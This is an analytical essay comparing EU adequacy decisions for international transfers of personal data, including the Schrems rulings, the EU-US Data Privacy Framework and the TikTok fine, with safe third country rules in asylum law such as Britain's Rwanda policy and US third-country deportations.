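The EU's 1995 data protection law did not define "adequate". The European Court of Justice did so in *Schrems* (2015), a case that began with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user. The court held that a country must ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. It can use different methods, but they have to work in practice, so a country that copied the GDPR but never investigated violations would not qualify. The Commission therefore has to examine what the authorities do as well as what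 the rules require.

The judges reasoned that, with a lower standard, companies could easily avoid European protection by sending data abroad for processing. They also held that courts should review the Commission's findings strictly.

Anyone whose data might go to an approved country can contest the approval by complaining to a national regulator, which must examine the complaint even though the Commission has found the country adequate. The regulator cannot overrule the Commission, but if it agrees with the complaint, it can go to a national court. That court can refer the question to the European Court of Justice, the only court that can strike down the Commission's decision. European judges can therefore review an official finding that a country is adequate, whereas in asylum law some legislatures have tried to settle by statute that a country is safe.

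### Review, withdrawal and the contractual fallback

The Commission must monitor approved countries continuously and review each decision at least every four years. If it learns that a country no longer protects data adequately, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, without retroactive effect. In urgent cases it can do so immediately. The Commission must then consult the country about how to fix the problem. It also publishes a list of places that have gained or lost approval.

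A country that loses its approval can still receive data. Under Article 46, an exporter can instead use contractual safeguards, usually standard clauses. The Commission drafts these clauses, and the exporter and the foreign recipient both sign them. A corporate group can also adopt binding internal rules.

A contract binds the recipient but not the recipient's government. Before relying on the clauses, the exporter therefore has to find out whether the other country's law and practice would let the recipient keep its promises. If they would not, the exporter must either add protection, such as replacing names with codes, or not send the data.

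When the Commission makes an adequacy decision, it assesses a country once on behalf of every exporter. Companies that rely on contracts instead have to do this work themselves, so a small software firm may have to form its own view of a foreign intelligence law. But contracts also make it less disruptive to withdraw an approval, because companies can sign the clauses in advance. Many exporters to the United States have done so, according to *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Skadden that Mondaq republished.

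### Onward transfer from Japan

The Commission approved Japan on 23 January 2019, and Japan recognised the EU at the same time. Japanese privacy law fell short of the GDPR on several points, including sensitive data and onward transfers. Japan closed these gaps beforehand with supplementary rules, as Hunton's *European Commission Adopts Japan Adequacy Decision* describes. The rules apply only to data transferred from the EU under the decision, so Japan did not have to rewrite its privacy law for other data.

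An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019) contains the rules for Japanese companies that pass European personal data to someone in another country. The company must generally explain the circumstances of the transfer to the person concerned and get their consent first. It does not need consent if the recipient is in a country that Japan recognises as having equivalent standards, or if a contract or binding group arrangement commits the recipient to equivalent protection. Some exceptions in Japan's general law also apply.

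The rules for European data are stricter than those for purely Japanese data. A company can also transfer purely Japanese data on the basis of the foreign recipient's certification under an international privacy framework, but that certification alone is not enough for European data.

Another supplementary rule requires a Japanese company that receives European data to record the purpose for which the data was sent. If the company passes the data to a second Japanese company, the second one must also record that purpose and use the data only for that purpose. Japan's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, can enforce the supplementary rules like any other part of the country's privacy law, and individuals can go to court.

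The exemption for countries on Japan's own list may be a weak point. If Japan recognised a country that the EU had not, European data could reach that country through Japan without consent or a contract. The Commission could respond only by reconsidering Japan's status. The same problem arises whenever a list of approved countries also accepts those countries' own lists, because each country added brings its own judgements about which others are adequate.

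### Onward transfer under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's current decision on the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A company joins by publicly committing to a set of privacy principles and certifying this to the US Department of Commerce, which keeps the list of members. Companies must recertify every year.

Suppose a German retailer sends customer records to an Ohio company that belongs to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the Ohio company wants an Indian firm to handle support calls. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) allows the Ohio company to pass on the records only for limited and specified purposes, and only under a contract (or a comparable arrangement within a corporate group) that requires the Indian firm to give the same protection the framework requires. If the Indian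 firm can no longer do so, it must tell the Ohio company. It must then stop processing the data, or the parties must fix the problem another way.

If the Indian firm gives part of the work to a subcontractor in the Philippines, the subcontractor must provide the same protection. The Ohio company must also take reasonable steps to check what its agents do and stop any unauthorised use. If something goes wrong along the chain, the company that controls the data is in principle liable unless it can prove it was not responsible.

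No official has to approve the transfer to India in advance, and India does not need an adequacy decision. This makes the rule easy to administer, and liability gives the Ohio company a reason to choose its contractors carefully. But the Department of Commerce sees the contract's privacy terms only if it asks for them. The Ohio company also has to know where the data has gone, which gets harder with each subcontractor.

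### Safe Harbor and false claims of membership

The Commission first found American protection adequate in 2000, for members of an earlier scheme called Safe Harbor. Companies joined by certifying their own compliance. By 26 September 2013 the scheme had 3,246 members, and the Commission had found that a significant number followed its principles only partly or not at all. The European Court of Justice held that self-certification can be reliable, but only if someone can detect and punish violations in practice.

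Similar problems continued under Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, which the Commission approved in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took action in about 22 cases. Some companies had claimed membership without completing the certification. Others had let their certification lapse but kept advertising it, and some had left the scheme without confirming that they still protected the data they had kept. The number of cases doesn't show how common these problems were, because the FTC could act only on cases it knew about.

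The 2023 framework has several measures against false claims of membership. A new member may not announce its membership until the Department of Commerce has put it on the list. The department has promised to search the internet for false claims, make random checks, and publish the names of companies it has removed and the reasons for their removal. A company that the department removes for persistent violations must return or delete the data it received.

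A company that leaves voluntarily can keep the data if it either confirms every year that it still applies the principles or protects the data by another approved method, such as the standard clauses. The department therefore has to track former members as well as current ones.

### How two approvals fell

The challenge that ended Safe Harbor concerned American surveillance, not compliance by companies. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of that surveillance, Schrems asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator rejected the complaint without investigating, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the European Court of Justice declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid.

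The judges pointed out that the principles bound the companies but not American authorities, and that the companies had to disregard them where national security required it. The Commission had not found that American law limited this surveillance or gave Europeans an effective way to challenge it. Procedures before the FTC did not provide one, because they dealt with commercial disputes and not with the conduct of the state.

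The Commission had known about much of this for almost two years. In November 2013 it wrote that Safe Harbor in its current form "cannot be maintained", but added that revoking it would harm the companies that used it. It left the decision in force and negotiated with the US government. This is good evidence that commercial and diplomatic pressure can keep a country on an approved list after the approving authority has recognised serious faults.

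Privacy Shield lasted four years. Schrems challenged that decision too, and in July 2020 the same court struck it down in *Schrems II*. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and that Europeans had no access to a body offering guarantees equivalent to those of a court.

The United States then made real changes to regain approval. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance and provided for a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe* (Fahey, 2025) states that no other country with an adequacy decision has such a court. The Commission issued its third adequacy decision for the United States in July 2023. This sequence suggests that a powerful country has a reason to improve its protections when judges can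 revoke its approval, even if the officials who granted it are reluctant to do so.

### The 2023 decision in court

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, the court below the European Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent of the American executive and that intelligence agencies could still collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior authorisation from a court or independent authority.

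The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, for reasons summarized in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025). The General Court noted that the Attorney General appoints the review court's judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog agency, and can dismiss them only for good reason. It held that the review court could be created by executive order rather than by an act of Congress, because essential equivalence does not require identical institutions. It also held that judicial review after bulk collection was enough.

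The General Court considered only the situation when the Commission adopted its decision. Its press release, which Malta's data protection authority reproduces in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (IDPC, 2025), states that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption". *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) points out that by the time of the judgment, President Trump had removed several members of the oversight board, leaving it unable to function. The General Court had relied on that board's role in appointing the review court's judges.

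Allioui sees a conflict with earlier case law, and the 2015 judgment does expressly require judges to consider events after a decision's adoption. The difference may be partly procedural, because Latombe challenged the decision directly, while Schrems's case reached the Court of Justice through a national court. The General Court noted that the Commission can suspend the approval if American safeguards disappear, but the Commission's behaviour in 2013 gives little reason to expect prompt action. Fahey calls the General Court's judgment a light-touch review and warns that its "historical" character may prove fatal.

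Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, which cover the appointment and dismissal of the review court's judges, that court's creation by executive order, the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection, and the president's power to secretly update the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. Dvoretzky and colleagues expect a ruling in the first half of 2027. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the Court of Justice has historically been more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court.

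### Trump v. Slaughter and a regulator's lost independence

In March 2025 President Trump also dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. In Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks*, Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, explained that the FTC was meant to supervise companies' use of European data while the oversight board supervised the government's.

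On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled a 1935 precedent and held that, because the FTC exercises executive power, the president must be able to remove its members at will. The European Commission's 2023 decision had described the FTC as an independent authority whose members the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That description was accurate when written, but the ruling made it false even though Congress had not repealed any privacy law.

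Schrems's organisation, the European Center for Digital Rights (noyb), called on the same day for an orderly withdrawal of the decision. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the EU treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. The United States had offered the FTC as that authority, and noyb counted 259 references to it in the 2023 decision. The group also argues that the Data Protection Review Court is no more secure, because the president can change the order it is based on at any time.

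The treaty argument is much stronger than one based on the number of references, which does not measure how much the decision depends on the FTC's independence. The GDPR's criteria also mention independent supervision. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026) concludes that the power to dismiss commissioners without cause is enough to put American oversight below the European standard, whether or not the president can also give them orders.

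The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position. Its chair wrote to the Commission about the ruling on 31 July (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). According to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt*, the board asked the Commission to assess its effect and report back. The board did not call the adequacy decision invalid or ask for its suspension.

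Officials on both sides responded at a conference in November, which Duball (2026) covered in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said the ruling had no practical impact. He said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, its existing orders remained in place, and companies, dispute bodies or arbitrators would resolve most complaints before they reached the agency. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that contractual safeguards did not depend on it. She said the Commission's assessment was ongoing.

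Greenstein showed that the FTC can still act, but this does not answer the objection. The GDPR requires supervision that is both effective and independent, and a regulator can have full legal powers and still be unwilling to use them against a company the president favours. Klingvall's distinction is more useful because it explains why the ruling leaves the limits on surveillance unchanged, but the GDPR requires adequate protection from companies as well as from governments.

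The officials could make a better argument from the Commission's treatment of airlines. In 2023 the Commission accepted the Department of Transportation, an ordinary cabinet department, as the enforcer for airlines, but partly because the department's administrative judges cannot be dismissed without good cause. The General Court relied on similar protection for the judges of the Data Protection Review Court. The FTC's commissioners have now lost this kind of protection.

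Verfassungsblog suggests there may be a simple remedy, noting that an executive order already establishes independent bodies to oversee surveillance. But a president can revoke an order as quickly as issue one, so the safeguard lasts only as long as the president wants it to, unless the approval lapses automatically when the order does.

More than 3,700 organisations participated in the framework in November 2026, up from more than 2,800 in October 2025. Dvoretzky and colleagues think the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision, partly because it has repeatedly approved the United States despite objections from regulators and courts. They expect its next periodic review in late 2027, and think a new court challenge begun in 2026 would not reach the European Court of Justice until 2029 or 2030. Schrems was drafting a challenge in August but had not filed it by mid-November. Latombe's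 appeal will come sooner, but none of its four grounds concerns the FTC. Transfers could therefore continue for several years after the change that called their legal basis into question.

### TikTok and remote access from China

China has no adequacy decision, so companies that send European data there have to rely on contracts. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, kept its European users' data on servers in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. But it allowed staff in China to access the data remotely, for instance for customer support and research. TikTok used the Commission's standard contractual clauses to cover this access.

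On 2 May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million. Of this, €485 million was for unlawful transfers to China and €45 million was for failing to tell users about them. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy did not name China or explain that staff there could access data stored elsewhere. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), this was the first European enforcement of transfer rules to involve China and the first to concern remote access rather than storage.

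The regulator judged transfers by where the people reading the data were. If an engineer in Beijing opens a file on a server in Singapore, the data is transferred to China, even if nobody saves a copy there. American export officials reached a comparable view of rented AI chips only in November 2026.

According to Mondaq's summary, TikTok argued that Chinese authorities had no legal basis to demand data that was held outside China and only viewed from inside it. The regulator did not accept this. TikTok's own legal assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differed materially from European standards. The company therefore had to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that its contracts and other measures overcame these problems, and the regulator concluded that it had not done so.

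Throughout the inquiry, which began in September 2021, TikTok also assured the regulator that it did not store European data on servers in China. In April 2025, near the end of the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it had discovered some there two months earlier and had since deleted it. Even an experienced authority investigating a single company could not easily establish where the data was.

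The regulator had also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. TikTok asked an Irish court to put this order on hold, estimating that it would lose billions of euros. Echo Live's *Court grants stay on suspension of TikTok data transfers to China* reports that the judge granted a temporary stay, so the remote access could continue during the appeal.

In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that, under the ruling on the burden of proof, a regulator does not have to study the foreign country's law itself. It can examine the exporter's assessment, and a gap in that assessment is enough to establish a violation. This is a considerable advantage for an authority with few specialists in Chinese law and no means of inspecting offices in Beijing.

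But the court also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer security measures, known as Project Clover, did not justify a milder order. The court cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider what TikTok should have to do. By the end of June the regulator was reconsidering the ban on transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

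## Safe third countries in asylum law

A safe third country is a country, other than an asylum seeker's own, that a government considers safe enough to send the person to. The receiving country usually then decides whether the person is a refugee. As with an adequacy decision for personal data, the sending government relies on foreign protections that it does not control, and the receiving country may send the person on to somewhere dangerous. Governments have sometimes declared countries safe on little evidence, and courts have had to decide when they may do so.

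### The ban on return and the origin of the concept

Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, which has 146 parties, bars states from returning refugees to places where their life or freedom would be threatened because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. Lawyers call this ban non-refoulement. The UN Convention against Torture and the European Convention on Human Rights also bar states from returning anyone to torture, whether or not they are refugees.

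The Refugee Convention does not mention safe third countries. The concept dates from 1989, when the executive committee of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, considered refugees who had found protection in one country and then moved on irregularly to another. It accepted that states could return these refugees to the first country if they would be safe from refoulement and could stay there in decent conditions.

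European governments soon extended this to countries where a person could have asked for protection. The Dublin Convention of 1990 made one European Community member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the one the applicant had entered first. In London in 1992, the Community's ministers agreed that a state could normally send applicants to a safe country outside the Community without examining their claims. Germany wrote the concept into its constitution the following year.

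Governments had practical reasons for adopting the safe third country concept. Western Europe received roughly 700,000 asylum applications in 1992. Some people applied in several countries in turn, while others went from state to state because none would take responsibility for them. Governments also argue that refugees are entitled to safety but not to a choice of country, and that people who can't choose will have less reason to pay smugglers. Critics reply that the concept moves responsibility to poorer countries with weaker asylum systems simply because they are on the route.

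### Chain refoulement

Chain refoulement occurs when a state indirectly returns a person to danger by sending them to a supposedly safe country, which then sends them on to danger, either directly or through other countries. For example, country A might send an Afghan asylum seeker to country B, which he crossed on his way. Officials in B might then reject his claim without an interview and deport him to country C, which puts him on a flight to Kabul.

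In *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023), the judgment on the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, the UK Supreme Court said that British courts have long interpreted Article 33 as prohibiting this kind of indirect return. A must therefore consider both how B will treat the Afghan and where B is likely to send him. A may not learn much about either from B's laws, since B's officials may not follow them.

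### Presumptions of safety in the European courts

In *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium had violated the ban on inhuman treatment by sending an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where he had entered the EU. Belgium made the transfer in 2009 on the assumption that Greece would examine his claim properly, although UNHCR had already asked it to suspend such transfers because of serious problems with the Greek asylum system. The court found that Belgium could not rely on Greece having signed the right treaties, because the Belgian authorities knew or should have known how Greek officials applied them.

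In *N.S.*, decided later that year, the European Court of Justice considered the case of an Afghan whom Britain wanted to return to Greece. It held that EU member states may presume that another member state respects asylum seekers' rights, but that this presumption cannot be conclusive. They must stop transfers if systemic failures create a real risk of inhuman treatment. A minor breach of an asylum rule does not rebut the presumption, because otherwise nearly any applicant could block a transfer and the Dublin system would not work.

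*Ilias and Ahmed v Hungary* (2019) concerned two Bangladeshi men who had entered Hungary from Serbia. Hungary had listed Serbia as a safe country by decree in July 2015. A few months later it removed the men to Serbia without examining their claims or properly considering the risk that Serbia would send them on to North Macedonia and then Greece. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may keep lists of safe countries, but held that a government must first analyse the listed country's asylum system. The Court found a violation because Hungary had not done this, and did not decide whether the men were refugees.

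The court also held that the authorities must gather up-to-date evidence on their own initiative. If UNHCR or a European body has documented general problems in a country, the government is presumed to know about them. An applicant in detention may have only a few days to prepare a case and no means of investigating a foreign asylum system. The right to rebut a presumption that the country is safe therefore gives little protection if the applicant alone has to find the evidence.

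### Britain's arrangement with Rwanda

In April 2022 the British government announced that it would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. It would refuse to consider their claims because they could have applied in another safe country, in most cases France. Rwanda would decide the claims, and people it recognised as refugees would stay there. The government wanted to deter dangerous journeys and disrupt people smuggling.

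In a memorandum and two diplomatic notes, Rwanda promised to follow the Refugee Convention, provide interpreters and legal help, give decisions in writing, and allow appeals to a minister and then to the High Court. The two governments would also set up a monitoring committee. But the memorandum was not binding in international law, and nobody could enforce it in court.

Under the clause on onward removal, if Rwanda rejected a claim and the person had no other right to stay, it could remove them only to a country where they had a right to reside. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that for most people this is their country of nationality. The clause therefore allowed Rwanda to return refugees to the country they had fled if its officials had wrongly rejected their claims.

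The government argued that wrong decisions would not matter because Rwanda had no agreements with other countries for returning rejected applicants. The judges called this "somewhat surprising". Rwanda had returned people before without such agreements.

### How the judges tested the assurances

On 15 November 2023 the five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the policy was unlawful. Under the test they applied, which comes from European human rights law, a court must decide for itself whether there are substantial grounds for believing that people would face a real risk of ill-treatment. The judges held that the court of first instance was wrong to rely heavily on a senior Foreign Office official's statement that Rwanda would keep its promises, and to require compelling evidence before it would reject that opinion.

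In an earlier case about deportation to Jordan, the European Court of Human Rights listed factors for judging such promises, including the receiving state's general human rights record, its laws and practices, whether anyone monitors compliance, and whether the state has kept similar promises before. A promise broken to one country also counts when another country decides whether to rely on a similar one.

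Most of the evidence came from UNHCR, which has worked in the Rwandan asylum system for years. Rwanda's immigration directorate was supposed to interview applicants and pass their files to a committee of senior officials. But it had summarily rejected 8% of the claims that UNHCR knew of between 2020 and June 2022, which it had no legal power to do. The committee's members were part-time and not specialists, and they often gave formulaic reasons or none. Applicants had been able to appeal to the High Court since 2018, but nobody had, so there was no evidence of how well this safeguard worked.

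The committee's decisions also differed sharply from British ones for nationalities that Britain was likely to send:

| Nationality | Claims rejected by the Rwandan committee, 2020–2022 | Claims granted in the UK, same period |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan | 100% | 74% |
| Syrian | 100% | 98% |
| Yemeni | 100% | 40% |

Rwanda and Britain assessed different applicants, so the gap does not measure exactly how many decisions Rwanda got wrong. But that difference seems unlikely to explain why Rwanda accepted no Syrians when Britain accepted nearly all who applied there. UNHCR attributed the rejections to a belief among Rwandan officials that people from the Middle East and Afghanistan should seek asylum in their own region.

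UNHCR also reported six recent expulsions of people who had asked for asylum at Kigali airport. Rwanda sent two Afghans back to Afghanistan through Dubai in March 2022, while it was negotiating with Britain. It sent a Syrian back to Syria through Turkey on 19 April, six days after signing the memorandum. The judges accepted that people arriving from Britain on planned flights would not face the same risk at the airport, but they regarded the cases as evidence of how Rwandan officials understood their obligations.

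### The earlier arrangement with Israel

Rwanda had made a similar promise to Israel. From late 2013 to 2018, Israel sent Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers to Rwanda under an agreement that expressly prohibited refoulement and provided for monitoring. UNHCR found that they routinely ended up in Uganda after clandestine transfers. Its evidence covered more than 100 people who had arrived in Rwanda in 2015 and 2016 and then gone to the Ugandan border or onto flights to Uganda. In three cases, only UNHCR's intervention prevented a return to Eritrea through Kenya.

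British officials told ministers in April 2021 that this arrangement had failed. Ministers do not appear to have investigated why or asked what Rwanda had promised. They later argued that the agreement was irrelevant because it was some years old and had different terms. The judges disagreed because Rwanda had recently promised a foreign government that it would respect non-refoulement and had apparently not done so.

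The judges accepted that Rwanda's leaders meant to honour the agreement with Britain and had financial and reputational reasons to do so. But they doubted whether Rwandan officials could make the large changes in procedure and attitudes that the agreement required, at least in the short term.

The UK Supreme Court reasoned that monitoring did not remove this doubt, because a committee might detect failures and lead to improvements over time, but too late for people whom Rwanda had already returned. Fear of the Rwandan government might also stop lawyers and others from reporting problems. The court's *Press Summary* (2023) notes that the British government itself had criticised Rwanda in 2021 over killings, disappearances and torture. A monitor's report is more useful when someone can still reverse the transfer, which is often impossible after refoulement.

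### Safety declared by statute

The government responded with a binding treaty, which the two countries signed on 5 December 2023. The refugee lawyer Guy Goodwin-Gill's *Introductory Note to R (AAA (Syria) and Others) v. Secretary of State* describes the treaty as a translation of the memorandum, and the accompanying legislation as an attempt to meet the court's objections.

The treaty had a much better clause on onward removal. Rwanda could not remove a relocated person to any country except the United Kingdom, and it had to make the person available for return if the United Kingdom asked. Even someone whose claim Rwanda had wrongly rejected would have been safe from deportation, as long as officials obeyed the clause. The treaty also provided for independent monitoring and binding settlement of disputes.

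The UK government asked Parliament to settle whether Rwanda was safe, rather than asking the courts to reconsider the question in light of the treaty. From 25 April 2024, the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* required officials and judges to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country. Courts could not consider claims that Rwanda would unlawfully send people to other countries, decide their cases unfairly or break the treaty.

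People with compelling evidence about their own circumstances could still argue that Rwanda was unsafe for them. But even then, the Act barred officials and courts from considering the risk of unlawful onward removal, which was the main risk the judges had identified five months earlier.

The House of Lords voted for a weaker presumption. One version of the bill on the UK Parliament website would have required decision-makers to treat Rwanda as safe "unless presented with credible evidence to the contrary". The presumption would also have depended on advice from the monitoring committee that Rwanda was following the treaty in practice. The final Act contained neither condition, had no expiry date, and did not require the government to review Rwanda's safety.

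A vote in Parliament could not improve the Rwandan asylum system. Supporters of the Safety of Rwanda Act could still reasonably argue that elected politicians should set policy and decide how much risk to accept, and that removals would deter nobody if each one led to months of litigation. *Seven things you should know about the Safety of Rwanda Act* (Nowak, 2024) reports the view of the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, that the Act was "defective" and "constitutionally improper".

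### The cost and end of the Rwanda policy

Britain never sent an asylum seeker to Rwanda under the policy, though four people went voluntarily. The Home Office (2024) put the cost up to June 2024 at £715 million, including spending on a related law, the Illegal Migration Act 2023. The total included £290 million in payments to Rwanda, £95 million for detention and reception centres, £50 million for flights, escorts and related costs, and £280 million for other items such as computer systems, lawyers and staff.

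Britain paid £270 million into an economic development fund for Rwanda, regardless of how many people Rwanda accepted. It had also agreed to pay up to £150,874 per person over five years for processing and support. If a person left Rwanda, these payments would stop and Britain would make a single payment of £10,000 to help with the departure. The per-person payments gave Rwanda some financial reason to let people stay, but the fixed payments gave it little reason to improve its asylum decisions.

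Keir Starmer cancelled the policy after becoming prime minister in July 2024. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) records that Parliament repealed the Act in December 2025 and that the treaty ended on 16 March 2026. In February 2025, while the Act was still in force, Britain had suspended some aid to Rwanda and restricted export licences because of Rwanda's alleged role in the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That dispute is separate from how Rwanda treats asylum seekers, but it shows that a statutory finding that a country is safe can remain in force after the friendly relations that helped produce it have deteriorated.

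Rwanda brought claims against Britain for two unpaid instalments of £50 million each and for failing to take in some of Rwanda's own refugees. The arbitrators rejected all the claims in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International arbitrators reject $134M claim by Rwanda against U.K* (2026). They found that the two governments had agreed in an exchange of notes that Britain would not pay the instalments.

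Because Britain sent no asylum seekers to Rwanda under the treaty, there is no direct evidence on whether regular removals would have deterred people from crossing the Channel. There is also no evidence on whether Rwanda would have kept its promises.

### The Canada–US agreement and the unofficial crossings

Canada and the United States signed a safe third country agreement in December 2002, and it took effect two years later. Asylum seekers generally have to make their claim in whichever of the two countries they reach first. Most people who travel through the United States and ask for asylum at the Canadian land border therefore have to go back. Exceptions include unaccompanied children and people with certain relatives in Canada.

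Until 2023 the agreement applied to people who arrived at official land crossings but not to those who crossed the border elsewhere. Canada would normally turn back a family that went to a border post, but the same family could make a claim in Canada if it walked across a few miles away. The most popular place to cross this way was Roxham Road, a rural road between New York State and Quebec. Canadian police intercepted 25,645 people between official crossings from January 2017 to March 2018, and the total had passed 40,000 by early 2019. Some people who crossed in winter lost fingers or toes to frostbite.

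The agreement gave asylum seekers a reason to avoid the border posts where officials could identify them in an orderly way. It probably didn't cause all the crossings, since many people had become afraid of American immigration policy after President Trump took office in 2017, but it helps explain where people crossed.

In March 2023 the two governments extended the agreement to the whole land border. It now covers people who cross between official posts and make a claim within 14 days. In return, Canada agreed to admit 15,000 more migrants from the Western Hemisphere legally. The change closed the Roxham Road route, but someone who stays hidden for 14 days can still claim asylum in Canada, so the rule now favors people who can pay a smuggler or have somewhere to hide.

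Canadian courts have also considered whether the United States is safe. In 2020 a federal judge struck the arrangement down because people whom Canada sent back faced detention there. A higher court reversed that ruling in 2021. In June 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim that the arrangement violated the right to liberty and security, largely because Canadian law has "safety valves" that let officials exempt people in particular cases. It sent a separate equality claim back to the lower court.

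Such exemptions keep a general presumption workable only if officials use them. In 2025, after the United States suspended the processing of asylum claims, Canadian lawyers began a new challenge. They argue that the United States no longer has a functioning asylum system to which Canada can return people.

### Looser rules in the European Union

EU law used to require that an applicant have a connection to the safe third country, such as family or earlier residence, that made it reasonable to go there. This would have been an obstacle to a scheme like Britain's, since none of the people who challenged their removal to Rwanda had any link to the country. But the requirement had lapsed in British law at the end of 2020.

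In 2024, 15 EU member states asked for stricter use of safe third countries. Under the revised EU rules that apply from June 2026, an applicant no longer needs a connection to the third country. It is enough that the applicant passed through the country on the way to the EU, or that the country has agreed to examine the claims of people sent there. Unaccompanied children are exempt from transfers based only on such an agreement.

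The change makes the concept more useful to governments, because a person's route is often hard to prove and the countries on it may refuse to take people back. It also lets a member state choose a destination mainly because that country's government is willing to accept people, perhaps in return for money. The receiving country must still meet the safety criteria, but the sending government has a strong interest in finding that it does.

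The EU has also adopted a common list of safe countries of origin, which includes Bangladesh, Egypt, India and Tunisia. Under this separate concept, a country's own citizens are presumed to be generally safe there, so member states can examine their claims faster, but an applicant can still show that the presumption is wrong in their case.

In 2024 the European Court of Justice limited how governments can use safe third country designations. Greece was treating Turkey as a safe third country although Turkey had stopped taking people back. The court allowed Greece to keep Turkey on its list, but not to reject a claim on that basis if Turkey would not admit the applicant. Without this limit, people could be stuck in Greece with no country willing to examine their claims.

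In August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Italy's list of safe countries of origin, which Italy had used to hold applicants from countries such as Bangladesh in centres in Albania. The court held that a member state may designate a safe country by statute, but that judges must be able to review the designation, and that both they and the applicant must have access to the evidence behind it. Britain's Rwanda Act would have failed this test because it required courts to treat Rwanda as safe.

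European governments are also planning "return hubs" outside the EU for people whose asylum claims they have rejected. CBS News' *5 European nations follow U.S. with plans for third-country deportations* reports that the EU has approved the idea and that five countries are going ahead. The host country would not have to decide those claims, but it could send people on to danger, so the sending government would still need to control onward removal.

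### American removals to third countries

The United States has gone furthest in sending people to countries with which they have no connection. *Third Country Deportation Watch*, a tracker run by the campaign groups Refugees International and Human Rights First, reports agreements with at least 35 countries, more than 25,000 people sent to 29 of them, and over $49 million in direct American payments. About 20,000 of these people went to Mexico, according to The Week's *Trump's third-country deportations*.

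The American government defends removals to third countries mainly by arguing that some people's home countries refuse to take them back, or that American law prohibits sending them there. The Department of Homeland Security emphasises serious criminals, although The Week's *Destination unknown* reports that most people removed to third countries have no criminal record. Officials also hope the prospect of removal to an unfamiliar country will persuade others to leave voluntarily.

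Immigration judges had granted many of the people removed an order called "withholding of removal", which prevents the government from deporting a person to a country where they would probably face persecution. The order does not prevent removal to another country, so the person can still end up back home if that country returns them.

Reporters and researchers have documented several such returns. *The Independent*'s "The US deported a gay asylum-seeker to a third country" describes Farah, a 21-year-old Moroccan woman who had fled her family's violence toward her for being gay. An American judge had ruled she could not be deported to Morocco, so the government sent her to Cameroon, where homosexuality is also illegal. After she told officials she would not be safe in Cameroon, she was flown to Morocco, where she is now in hiding. The Associated Press, which reported the story, saw her protection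 order.

Equatorial Guinea received $7.5 million and reportedly 32 people under its agreement. allAfrica's *African States Shouldn't Help the U.S. Endanger Refugees*, an opinion article based partly on an interview, describes two Cameroonian women whom Equatorial Guinea sent back to Cameroon although American judges had found they would probably face persecution there. When one of them asked about asylum, an official laughed and told her it did not exist in the country. Rights groups say Equatorial Guinea had already returned at least 17 other people. The country is a party to the Refugee Convention but has no national asylum system, so checking only its treaty commitments would have been badly misleading.

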